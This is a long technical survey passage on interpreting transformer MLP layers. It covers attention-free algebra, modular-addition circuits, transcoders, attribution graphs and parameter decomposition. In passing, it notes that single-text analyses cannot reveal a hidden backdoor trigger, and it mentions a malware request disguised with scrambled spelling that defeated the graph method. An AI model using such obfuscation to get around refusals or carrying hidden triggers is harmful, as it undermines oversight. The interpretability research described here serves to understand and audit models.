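Removing normalization hardly hurts performance. For the largest model, the loss on held-out web text was 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its normalization. Training for longer didn't close the gap. In the version of GPT-2 Small without normalization, the estimated effects of heads matched the true ones exactly, as expected from the algebra. Attribution patching, a different technique that estimates the effect of replacing an activation, did not become significantly more accurate, so normalization was apparently not the main source of its errors.

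The largest model failed badly on one dataset, The Pile, where its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median losses were close, and a very small number of texts caused the difference. The failure disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out texts with tokens that never occur in the web text used for the extra training. So normalization may do little on familiar text but limit the damage on unfamiliar text, where Olah most wants explanations to hold.

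Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling. That seems right about what GPT-2-sized models need, but the original models could still use it. Earlier researchers had identified "confidence neurons" in GPT-2, which are thought to regulate the model's certainty through normalization, much as the component in the example above does. These neurons are inactive in the models without normalization. An explanation that is exact for one of these models is therefore only approximately true of the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution when substituting one model for the other.

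The result may also not carry over to newer designs. GPT-2's MLP layers multiply their input by one matrix before the activation function. Many current models use gated MLP layers, which multiply the input by two matrices, apply an activation function to one of the results, and then multiply the two results entry by entry. Doubling a large input to one of GPT-2's MLP layers roughly doubles the output, but in a gated layer it can roughly quadruple the output. Gated layers therefore have a greater need for something that keeps their input from growing, and the GPT-2 experiments don't test whether they can work without it.

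### What one can still multiply around a neuron

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the stream has d dimensions, the query, key, value and output matrices of a layer's heads have 4d² entries in total, while W_in and W_out have 8d². Elhage and colleagues therefore expected that one could understand less than one-third of a large model by studying attention alone, because many heads also read from MLP layers or write to them.

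One can still multiply weights on either side of the activation function. In a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and with normalization set aside, the inputs to the neurons at position i are

```
W_in W_E t_i  +  Σ_h Σ_j≤i A^h_ij (W_in W_OV^h W_E) t_j
```

This is the same formula as for the logits of a one-layer model, but with W_in in place of W_U. Each neuron has one list of token weights for the direct path and one for each head. Elhage and colleagues compare such a neuron to one in an image network, which has a separate set of weights for each relative position. On the output side, W_U W_out gives the effect of each neuron in the last MLP layer on each logit.

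What goes missing is the connection between the two sides. Suppose that on "The keys are on the", some neuron gets −1.0 from the present token "the", and a head that puts 0.4 of its attention on each of "keys" and "on" adds 1.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. If we replace either word with a neutral one and leave the attention unchanged, a ReLU neuron gives

```
words present      neuron's input             activation
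keys and on        -1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 =  1.0       1.0
keys only          -1.0 + 1.2       =  0.2       0.2
on only            -1.0 + 0.8       = -0.2       0.0
neither            -1.0                          0.0
```

The word "keys" raises the neuron's activation by 1.0 when "on" is present and by 0.2 when it isn't. No single number can therefore describe how much "keys" raises the logit of "table" through this neuron, so we can't write this path as a matrix of token-to-token effects. We can only describe the neuron's inputs and outputs, and hope that it represents some intermediate feature.

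Elhage and colleagues had some reason for this hope, since neurons have a privileged basis and outnumber the stream's dimensions. In practice, they found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In deeper models one also has to work out how one MLP layer affects the next, and the product of weights connecting them has no tokens at either end.

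### One layer as many linear maps

A small example shows what the activation function does to the algebra. Take two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)
```

Call a neuron active when its input is positive. The two neurons divide the plane into four regions, and f is a different linear function in each:

| Region | Active neurons | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
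| x1 is greater than the size of x2 | both | 2 x1 |
| x2 is greater than the size of x1 | first | x1 + x2 |
| −x2 is greater than the size of x1 | second | x1 − x2 |
| −x1 is greater than the size of x2 | neither | 0 |

If we ignore the ReLUs and multiply W_out by W_in, we get 2 x1, which is correct only in the first region. The product also gives x2 a weight of zero, although x2 affects the output in two of the regions. The vision researchers had the same problem with neurons that detect texture boundaries, where opposite effects cancelled in the product.

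Every additional neuron cuts across the existing regions. Three neurons can divide a plane into as many as seven, and n neurons can divide a space with d dimensions into at most

```
C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d)
```

regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For a ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons and a 768-dimensional input, this comes to about 10^748. Ordinary text reaches only a tiny fraction of them, but no list of regions could serve as an explanation. A smooth activation function such as GeLU has no sharp boundaries, but the slope of each neuron still changes with its input.

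Depth makes this worse. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that a product of k matrices of size m × m is itself an m × m matrix, so m² numbers describe it however large k is. With a nonlinear step between the matrices, describing the result generally takes all km² numbers.

A function with many regions can still have a short description. In the example, f(x) = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|). This formula covers all four regions, but finding it took an insight about the function, and multiplying the weights would not have produced it.

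### Freezing neurons

Freezing the attention pattern makes a head linear, and freezing which neurons are active does the same for an MLP layer. For ReLU neurons, we record which ones are active on one text, using a one for active and a zero for inactive, and put these values on the diagonal of a matrix D. On that text, the MLP layer is the linear map W_out D W_in.

Freezing D is much less useful than freezing attention. A head's OV circuit is the same in every text, and the attention pattern only sets how much of it to apply at each position, whereas D is in the middle of the product, so changing D changes the table. We could keep the tables fixed by giving each neuron its own, but then an MLP layer would have 3,072 tables, compared with 12 for an attention layer. The frozen numbers are also harder to interpret. An attention pattern shows which positions a head read from, but we can't understand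 a row of 3,072 ones and zeros until we know what the neurons represent.

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) writes a whole transformer as one linear operation for a given text by freezing every nonlinear part. Attention patterns and the σ of each normalization become fixed numbers. For a neuron with input z and activation function g, the fixed number is the ratio g(z)/z, which multiplied by z gives the neuron's true output. Each part of the model is then a matrix that acts on all positions and dimensions at once, and the product of these matrices is a tensor that connects every dimension of every input position to every dimension of every output position.

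For the five tokens of "The keys are on the" and a 768-dimensional stream, the tensor has about 15 million entries. Atad and colleagues condense it into a table with one entry for each pair of positions. In one version, the entries for a chosen output token add up to its logit, apart from biases, so each entry can count as the contribution of one input token. When they altered the input and observed how the output changed, these tables reflected the model's behaviour better than earlier ways of combining attention patterns did.

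The tensor reproduces the output exactly, but only for the text it was computed on, so it can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from that text.

The ratios can also give wrong predictions for small changes. For a GeLU neuron with an input of −1, the output is −0.159 and the ratio is 0.159. If the input rises to −0.9, the ratio predicts that the output will rise to −0.143, but it actually falls to −0.166. A local linear approximation uses the function's slope instead of the ratio and correctly predicts the fall. *Case studies in reverse engineering sparse autoencoder* applies this approach to MLP layers to trace how small GeLU models compute particular features, and finds that the results agree with those of causal methods. However, using the slope leaves a constant that belongs to none of the inputs. A single frozen number can't in general both make the contributions add up to the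 output, as the ratio does, and correctly predict small changes, as the slope does.

### Replacing the activation function with a polynomial

We can avoid a separate map for each text by approximating the activation function with a polynomial. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU neuron follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best quadratic approximation is then

```
ReLU(z)  ≈  0.20 + 0.50 z + 0.20 z²
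```

It accounts for about 97% of the variance in the neuron's output. If the input z is a sum u + v of contributions from two tokens, then z² = u² + 2uv + v², and the middle term describes how the tokens interact. Each coefficient of the expanded polynomial is a fixed number computable from the weights, much like an entry in the one-layer tables, except that some entries belong to pairs of tokens.

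*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) finds that quadratic approximations of this type explain over 95% of the variance in the outputs of its trained networks. When the fit is good, one can interpret an MLP layer through the eigenvectors of the quadratic's coefficients. The fit worsens during training, which the paper takes as evidence that networks start out simple and become more complex.

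An approximation that fits typical inputs can fail on unusual ones. At z = −5, the quadratic above gives 2.7, while ReLU gives 0. A polynomial of higher degree fits better over a wider range, but the number of terms grows quickly. For 768 inputs and one output:

```
degree      number of terms
2           296,065
3           about 76 million
5           about 2.3 trillion
```

Stacking layers also multiplies the degrees. Two quadratic layers give a polynomial of degree 4, and 12 of them give one of degree 4,096. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, note that ordinary activation functions typically create interactions of all orders between features, so cutting the expansion off at any degree loses something. (The bilinear layers that they recommend are exactly quadratic and need no approximation.)

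In 2022, Redwood Research tried expanding models into terms of increasing order but didn't publish the results. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall running into computational problems soon after they began including higher-order terms. By the fifth order, the expressions were so large that they were hard to compute efficiently, although the team wrote a lot of code to do so. Greenblatt still finds this style of interpretability somewhat promising but thinks it is probably the wrong strategy, because it doesn't match how models work.

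Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that the difficulty isn't only the amount of computation required. A biologist can describe a cell in terms of proteins because the parts of a protein are attached and interact far more strongly with each other than with anything else. The two doubt that transformers have comparable units. Any description at a higher level than the architecture's own equations may lose a lot of detail. This is their impression from unpublished work, and they give no figures, but it would explain why cutting off the expansion never gave a satisfying summary. At least one small MLP layer does have a good higher-level description, though.

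### The best-explained MLP layer

The layer belongs to models that do modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 3 = 2. The models studied by Yip and colleagues use 59 numbers instead of 12. Each model's input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign. The model must give the highest logit to the number c, which is a + b, minus 59 if the sum is 59 or more.

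Nanda and colleagues worked out much of the algorithm in 2023 by writing the models' weights in terms of sines and cosines. The model places each number on a circle, so that the number a has the coordinates (cos ka, sin ka). The frequency k determines how far around the circle one moves when a increases by 1. The logit of a possible answer c is roughly proportional to

```
cos(k(a + b - c))
```

which is largest when c is the correct answer. At a single frequency, several wrong answers score almost as well, so the model uses a handful of frequencies and adds the results. Only the correct answer does well at all of them.

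To compute this, the model has to get from the positions of a and b to the position of a + b. Nanda and colleagues proposed that it multiplies coordinates, using the identity

```
cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka · cos kb - sin ka · sin kb
```

Zhong and colleagues called this the "clock" algorithm later that year, and found that some models use a different one, which they named "pizza". In a pizza model, attention takes the average of the two points, and the MLP layer doubles the angle of the result. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees:

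```
sum       angles           average point              doubled angle    answer
2 + 4     60° and 120°     at 90°,  length 0.87       180°             6
11 + 3    330° and 90°     at 30°,  length 0.50       60°              2
1 + 7     30° and 210°     at the centre, length 0    none             ?
```

The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is at the centre and has no angle. Accordingly, the logits in a pizza model have an extra factor that shrinks towards zero as the points approach opposite sides:

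```
|cos(k(a - b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b - c))
```

Neither study explained how the MLP layer computes its output. Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues ran it on every possible input to confirm that it doubles angles, a check that amounts to a lookup table.

### How neurons double an angle

Yip and colleagues studied pizza models with 512 ReLU neurons and attention fixed at one half for each number. They found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own angle φ on the circle for that frequency. The neuron is active when the average point lies within 90 degrees of φ, and its output points in the direction 2φ. In the main model, the output angles matched the doubled input angles almost perfectly.

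Six neurons are enough to show why this works. Space their angles evenly, and let the average point have length 1 and lie at 60 degrees:

```
neuron's angle            0°      60°     120°     180°, 240°, 300°
activation               0.5      1.0      0.5      0
direction it writes       0°     120°     240°      -
```

The three outputs add up to a vector of length 0.5 that points to 120 degrees, which is double the original angle. Six neurons are too few to do this well everywhere. For a point at 45 degrees they give about 81 degrees instead of 90. With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral whose value we know:

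```
∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) cos(k(a + b - c))      with s = k(a + b)/2
```

The integral runs once around the circle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve, as in standard numerical integration.

Yip and colleagues tested the account by using it to prove an error bound for the layer from its weights alone, in the manner of a compact proof. They split ReLU into a linear part, which they could compress into a table, and a part proportional to the absolute value of the input. For the absolute-value part, the height of the curve changes by at most 2 for each unit of φ, so a rectangle's width and the position of its neuron limit its error. Adding up these limits, with an allowance for output angles that aren't exactly double, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The bound can be computed without running the layer on any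 input, in time that grows with the number of neurons.

At the four frequencies of the main model, the bound on the relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Any bound below 1 is informative, since an error of 1 would be as large as the quantity itself. But running the layer on every input gave actual errors of 0.03 to 0.05. The bound is loose because the errors from overlaps and gaps between the rectangles largely cancel, and Yip and colleagues don't know an efficient way to prove that they do. Gross and colleagues had run into the same obstacle in their attention-only models.

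The bound also establishes less than the one from Gross and colleagues, which guaranteed how often a whole model answers correctly. This one shows that part of the MLP layer approximates an integral. The account doesn't fit every model. Of 151 models trained from different starting points, 100 had neurons whose main input and output frequencies always matched, and the integral was a good approximation in most of those 100.

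### A formula that fits for the wrong reason

The main model's attention is fixed and its neurons double angles, yet the clock formula accounts for 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula for only 86%. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the model uses the clock algorithm.

The explanation is in a smaller part of the weights, which makes most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. On the 12-hour clock, doubling the frequency puts both 1 and 7 at 60 degrees, so their average is no longer at the centre. The correct answer, 8, is directly opposite, at 240 degrees on the original clock, and the neurons' weights at the doubled frequency include a half turn that corrects for this. This response helps most where the pizza algorithm is weakest, and the combined logits are close to the clock formula. When Yip and colleagues considered only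 the absolute-value part of ReLU, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance and the clock formula for 85%.

So a formula can account for 98% of the variance and still not be faithful, and in this case it took a study of individual neurons to show this.

### Why this layer was tractable

Much of the success depended on the task. Mathematicians already understood the symmetry of addition on a circle, so researchers knew to look for sines and cosines. Almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency, and within a frequency a single number, the angle φ, can order the neurons. This ordering let Yip and colleagues turn a sum over more than a hundred neurons into one integral that they could solve. They could also check every approximation against the true values, because the models have only 59 × 59, or 3,481, possible inputs. Because attention was constant, the MLP layer was the only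 nonlinear step.

Yip and colleagues believe some of their steps could help with other MLP layers, even where no exact formula exists. One is to separate the input directions that matter for the output from those that don't, then sort the neurons by the directions that matter. But in a language model, nobody knows these directions in advance, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features has no single place in the order.

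## Replacing the MLP layers of a trained model with readable parts

An MLP layer would be easier to explain if each neuron responded to one thing and only a few were active at a time. Trained models have few such neurons, but researchers can train a replacement layer that comes closer to this ideal. Path expansion then becomes useful again, with the new layer's units, called features, as readable intermediate steps between the tokens and the logits.

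### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer trained to imitate an MLP layer's output from its input. Leaving out biases, for an input x it computes

```
features:        a = ReLU(W_enc x)
output:          ŷ = W_dec a
training loss:   ‖ŷ - MLP(x)‖²  +  λ Σ_i a_i
```

The first part of the loss penalizes errors, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each feature has an encoder vector e (a row of W_enc), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector d (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the stream.

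A transcoder has the same form as the MLP layer it replaces, so we can compute the same products of weights for the original neurons as for the transcoder. But the transcoder's units are easier to interpret, and few of them are active at once. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct their own input activations.

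Now take a feature s in one layer and a feature t in a later one. With normalization set aside, s contributes to the input of t by two kinds of direct route:

```
at the same position:                      a_s · (e_t^T d_s)
from position j to i, through one head:    a_s · A_ij · (e_t^T W_OV d_s)
```

The second bracket is an entry of an OV circuit, with the decoder vector in place of a token's embedding and the encoder vector in place of a row of W_U. Both brackets come from the weights alone, while the activation a_s and the attention A_ij depend on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues use this separation to distinguish what the weights imply for every input from what happens on a particular one. A path can also start at a token, using W_E, or end at a logit, using W_U.

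### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) turned this into a procedure for explaining a single prediction, and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

They began by training cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

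```
features in layer l:     a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)
MLP output of layer l:   ŷ^l = Σ_k≤l W_dec^(k→l) a^k
```

JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The largest of these transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, give shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven successive features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. In a pair of graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for the same prompt, paths from the tokens to the logits had an average length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

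To explain a prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and freeze the attention patterns and the σ of each normalization. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's. The resulting model reproduces the original model's logits exactly on that one prompt.

Every remaining interaction between active features is now linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. Its weight adds up all the routes through attention heads and residual connections from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. For "The keys are on the", the edges into a made-up "household surfaces" feature at the last position might be

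```
                            activation   attention   weight
"keys" feature at "keys"       2.0     ×    0.4    ×   1.5    =   1.2
"on" feature at "on"           1.0     ×    0.4    ×   2.0    =   0.8
embedding of "the"                                               -0.5
error terms                                                       0.1
total                                                             1.6
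```

If the feature's threshold is 1.0, it is active at 1.6. The edges add up to exactly 1.6, but they don't directly show what would happen without "keys". Removing the "keys" edge, which contributes 1.2, leaves 0.4. This is below the threshold, so the feature's activation would fall to zero.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the logits. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing those groups in the original model.

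For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts a last digit of 2, from 6+6. The graph correctly identified two separable paths but didn't fully predict the effect of disturbing one.

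### How much of the model the graphs capture

A harder test is to replace all the MLP layers and leave out the error terms. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. This figure understates the match on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features.

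Error terms make a graph exact but explain nothing, because they have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the logits traced back to the tokens, and the rest came from error terms. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% traced back to the tokens. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show why Haiku refused.

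The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used the method in a series of case studies of Haiku. Only about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a second-hand summary of the research. That figure depends on what the people reading the graphs judged satisfying, so it isn't a measured success rate. The published cases are also favourable, because Ameisen and colleagues focused on behaviours in which the choice of where to attend wasn't the crucial step.

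Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the original and in the substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the substitute could get the size of the effects badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. They suspect that freezing normalization partly causes this.

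### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the weights it uses also connect features that the prompt doesn't activate. For two features at the same position, Ameisen and colleagues define a virtual weight, the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the vectors the source writes to the layers in between. Virtual weights don't depend on the text, so a table of them seems like the natural successor to the token tables of a one-layer model.

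In practice, many of the largest entries make no sense. The researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, and many involved unrelated concepts. These are interference weights, like the "utions" entry in the tiny model of Turner and colleagues. Superposition produces them here too, because the transcoder has far more features than the stream has dimensions.

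By a rough calculation, two random directions in a stream of 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, which is harmless. But among 10 million random directions, about 500 would have a cosine above 0.14 with any given direction, and the largest would be around 0.19. A real but modest connection could easily rank below hundreds of accidental ones. An accidental connection does little damage to the model if its two features are never active together, but the weight alone doesn't show whether that is the case.

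Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by the source's average activation on real text, counting each occasion in proportion to the target's activation:

```
                             virtual    average source    adjusted
                             weight     activation        weight
never active together         0.8          0.0              0.0
often active together         0.1          3.0              0.3
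```

(The numbers are made up.) The adjusted list for the game feature was much easier to interpret. But besides removing noise, the adjustment also ranks some extremely small virtual weights near the top because the features they connect occur together so often.

The adjusted weight also misses inhibition. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. If the suppression always works, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection may be essential. Attribution graphs miss these connections too, because they include only active features. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and concentrated on features active in at least one of the two.

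The virtual weights were clearest when the researchers restricted them to features active on two-digit addition. For example, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5. The restricted weights describe many sums at once, which no single graph does, but the researchers had to choose the narrow domain first. The weights also leave out all the information that attention moves between positions.

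### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing attention can remove the most interesting part of an explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", an induction head supplies "Sally". The attribution graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier researchers could explain more of this behavior in two-layer models.

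One remedy is to expand the attention scores over pairs of features as well, with p active at position i and q at position j:

```
s_ij  ≈  Σ_p Σ_q a_p a_q (d_p^T W_QK d_q) / √d_head
```

In the "Aunt Sally" text, we would expect a large term to pair an "Aunt" feature at the last position with a feature at "Sally" that records the preceding word. An extension that Kamath and colleagues published later in 2025 lets attribution graphs include feature pairs like this one, which explain why a head attends to a position.

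The number of terms is a difficulty, since a single score in one head has 10,000 terms when 100 features are active at each position. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that Kamath and colleagues' approach doesn't find units spread over several heads. The softmax also remains, so a large term for "Sally" still has to be compared with the scores of every other position.

### The right output by the wrong method

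The most serious objection to transcoders is that they can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different mechanism from the one the layer uses. Chris Olah, who took part in the attribution-graph work, wrote that he had underappreciated how much changed when researchers moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what the activations contain, and many such descriptions can be valid, whereas a transcoder describes how the layer computes its outputs and can get this wrong even when its own outputs are right.

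In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original network computes the absolute value of each input x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Most inputs are zero on any given example. A transcoder trained on this network recovers the two features for each input almost exactly.

Olah then repeated one example, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), in the training data. With 5% repetition, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to this example and produces the whole answer by itself. The ordinary features for the three inputs shifted so that they no longer responded to it. The original network has no special mechanism for this example, but the transcoder learned one because the penalty on active features is smaller for one feature than for three.

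To see what goes wrong, suppose the extra feature computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs:

```
first three inputs    original network     extra feature
(1,   1, 1)           (1,   1, 1)          (1,   1,   1)
(0.9, 1, 1)           (0.9, 1, 1)          (0.9, 0.9, 0.9)
```

Both are correct on the repeated example. But an attribution graph built from the extra feature would show each output depending on all three inputs, when each output depends only on its own input.

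The second row differs because the two functions have different slopes. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian (the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input) and the original's. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing feature, although some ordinary features remained slightly off. He doesn't present the penalty as a full solution. A transcoder could reduce it artificially with features that have steep slopes but are barely active, and in a real model superposition blurs the Jacobian, so a perfect match would copy noise. He describes the whole note as preliminary.

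Olah also gives a reason why the problem may be limited: an ordinary transcoder has to match the model after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same program. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their early features can supply the outputs of later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a toy model with true-or-false inputs in which the transcoder rewrites a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

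A simple example shows the incentive. Suppose a model's first layer computes u, which is 1 if a and b are both true, and its second layer checks whether u and c are both true. When all three inputs are true, a faithful transcoder needs one active feature per layer. An unfaithful transcoder can use one first-layer feature that detects a, b and c together and writes the outputs of both layers, and a second feature for when a and b are true but c is false. It is correct on all eight input combinations with at most one active feature. But if we set u to 0 inside the original model when all three inputs are true, the model's final answer becomes false, while the unfaithful transcoder predicts no change.

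Something similar may have happened with Copenhagen. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph has no such loop, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge makes it unfaithful if the original model has one.

Transcoders don't offer a unique explanation either. Ameisen and colleagues studied twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features, so what counts as one step in the explanation depends on the size the researchers choose. The explanations are also long, since a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

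### Splitting the weights instead of replacing the layers

Parameter decomposition keeps the model's own architecture and divides its weights into parts, rather than using a substitute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this approach by arguing that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

Braun and colleagues proposed the first version in 2025. They treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and looked for simple components that add up to it, each needed on only a few inputs. Every component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of compute. Researchers also had to guess how many components an input should use.

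Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this cheaper by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

```
original matrix:     W      =  Σ_c u_c v_c^T
altered matrix:      W'(x)  =  Σ_c m_c u_c v_c^T      m_c random, between g_c(x) and 1
```

The number g_c(x) is the piece's causal importance on input x, which small auxiliary networks learn to predict. If it is 1, the piece has to stay whole. If it is 0, it should be possible to shrink the piece by any amount without changing the output. Training has three aims:

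- the pieces add up to the original weights,
- the network gives the same output with W' as with W, and
- the importances are as small as possible.

There can be more pieces than the rank of W, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

Shrinking the pieces at random prevents the method from producing what amounts to a lookup table. If the method only had to work when all the unimportant pieces were removed together, it could create a separate piece for each training example that produces the right output for that example, plus one leftover piece to make the sum correct. Under random shrinking, the pieces for other examples stay partly switched on and spoil the output.

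Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms were already known. Some store more features than they have dimensions, one processes many inputs with compressed weights, and others spread a mechanism over several layers. The method recovered the correct mechanisms in all of them, including two networks that the earlier version had struggled with. This is better evidence than a match on outputs, because a wrong decomposition would have been visible. However, the researchers used the known answers to group the rank-one pieces into larger mechanisms, which isn't possible for a language model.

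### The largest model decomposed so far

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices it decomposes. Besides shrinking pieces at random, it uses an adversary that searches for the most harmful way to shrink the supposedly unimportant ones. The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 on average matter at each position.

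| What the model runs with | Loss | Share of original training compute that gives this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses look close, but the last column shows how much of what the model learned late in training is missing.

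The adversary is a harder test. After 20 steps of searching, it could shift the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83. After 320 steps it could shift them by 40, so some combinations of "unimportant" pieces can severely distort the output. The paper argues against aiming for perfect resistance, because an adversary can make random noise add up across parts of the network that do nothing useful on that input. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with noise in their proofs. But the paper doesn't settle how much resistance is enough.

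One case study shows why the choice of test matters. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. A graph of 14 pieces reproduces this prediction when everything else is switched off, but fails completely when the adversary can switch other pieces partly back on. Even for the simpler prediction after "< u", a graph chosen with the adversary in place needed 162 pieces.

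The method handles attention layers as well as MLP layers, and its pieces can span several heads. In one layer, a single query piece and a single key piece produce much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction destroyed that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

The decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested both on matching objectives. A clearer difference is that the decomposition kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces as the researchers increased the number available eightfold, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion.

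The explanation is not unique, despite that stability. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites a comparison of full decompositions of this model from different random starting points. The best-matching pieces had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, both for the directions they read and for the directions they write.

Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the four-layer model as the largest that anyone had fully decomposed. They also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. For this model, they explained only what it does on chosen texts and left everything else in one catch-all component per matrix. For the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they found 248 pieces. They then swapped the directions that two pairs of these pieces write. The edited model completed the first prompt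 with "pd" and the second with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed.

The training did not optimize for such a swap, so this is good evidence that the pieces are faithful for these prompts. But the prompts are an easy case because the model had memorized two short phrases. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a model has several redundant mechanisms for a task, the decomposition may keep one and lose the others.

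Parameter decomposition is arguably more faithful than transcoders, because its pieces add up to the model's own weights. It shortens the explanation of a single input, where only about 2% of the pieces matter, but not the explanation of the whole model. Each piece in the four-layer model takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, so 10,000 of them take between 15 and 38 million, about as many as the original matrices contain. Many pieces respond to coherent kinds of text, and they score about as well as transcoder features on an automated test of interpretability.

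The decomposition also leaves the activation function in place. It splits the matrices on either side of the function, but several pieces can still affect the same neuron. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* graphs which pieces influence which others, but concedes that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph without the model itself.

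## Training models whose layers can be multiplied out

Transcoders and parameter decomposition start from a trained model and work around its activation functions. Another option is to train a model without them. If every layer only adds and multiplies, the algebra that works for attention-only models also works for MLP layers.

### A layer without an activation function

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without the activation function, which leaves only the product of two linear maps:

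```
m = W_out [ (W_1 x) ⊙ (W_2 x) ]
```

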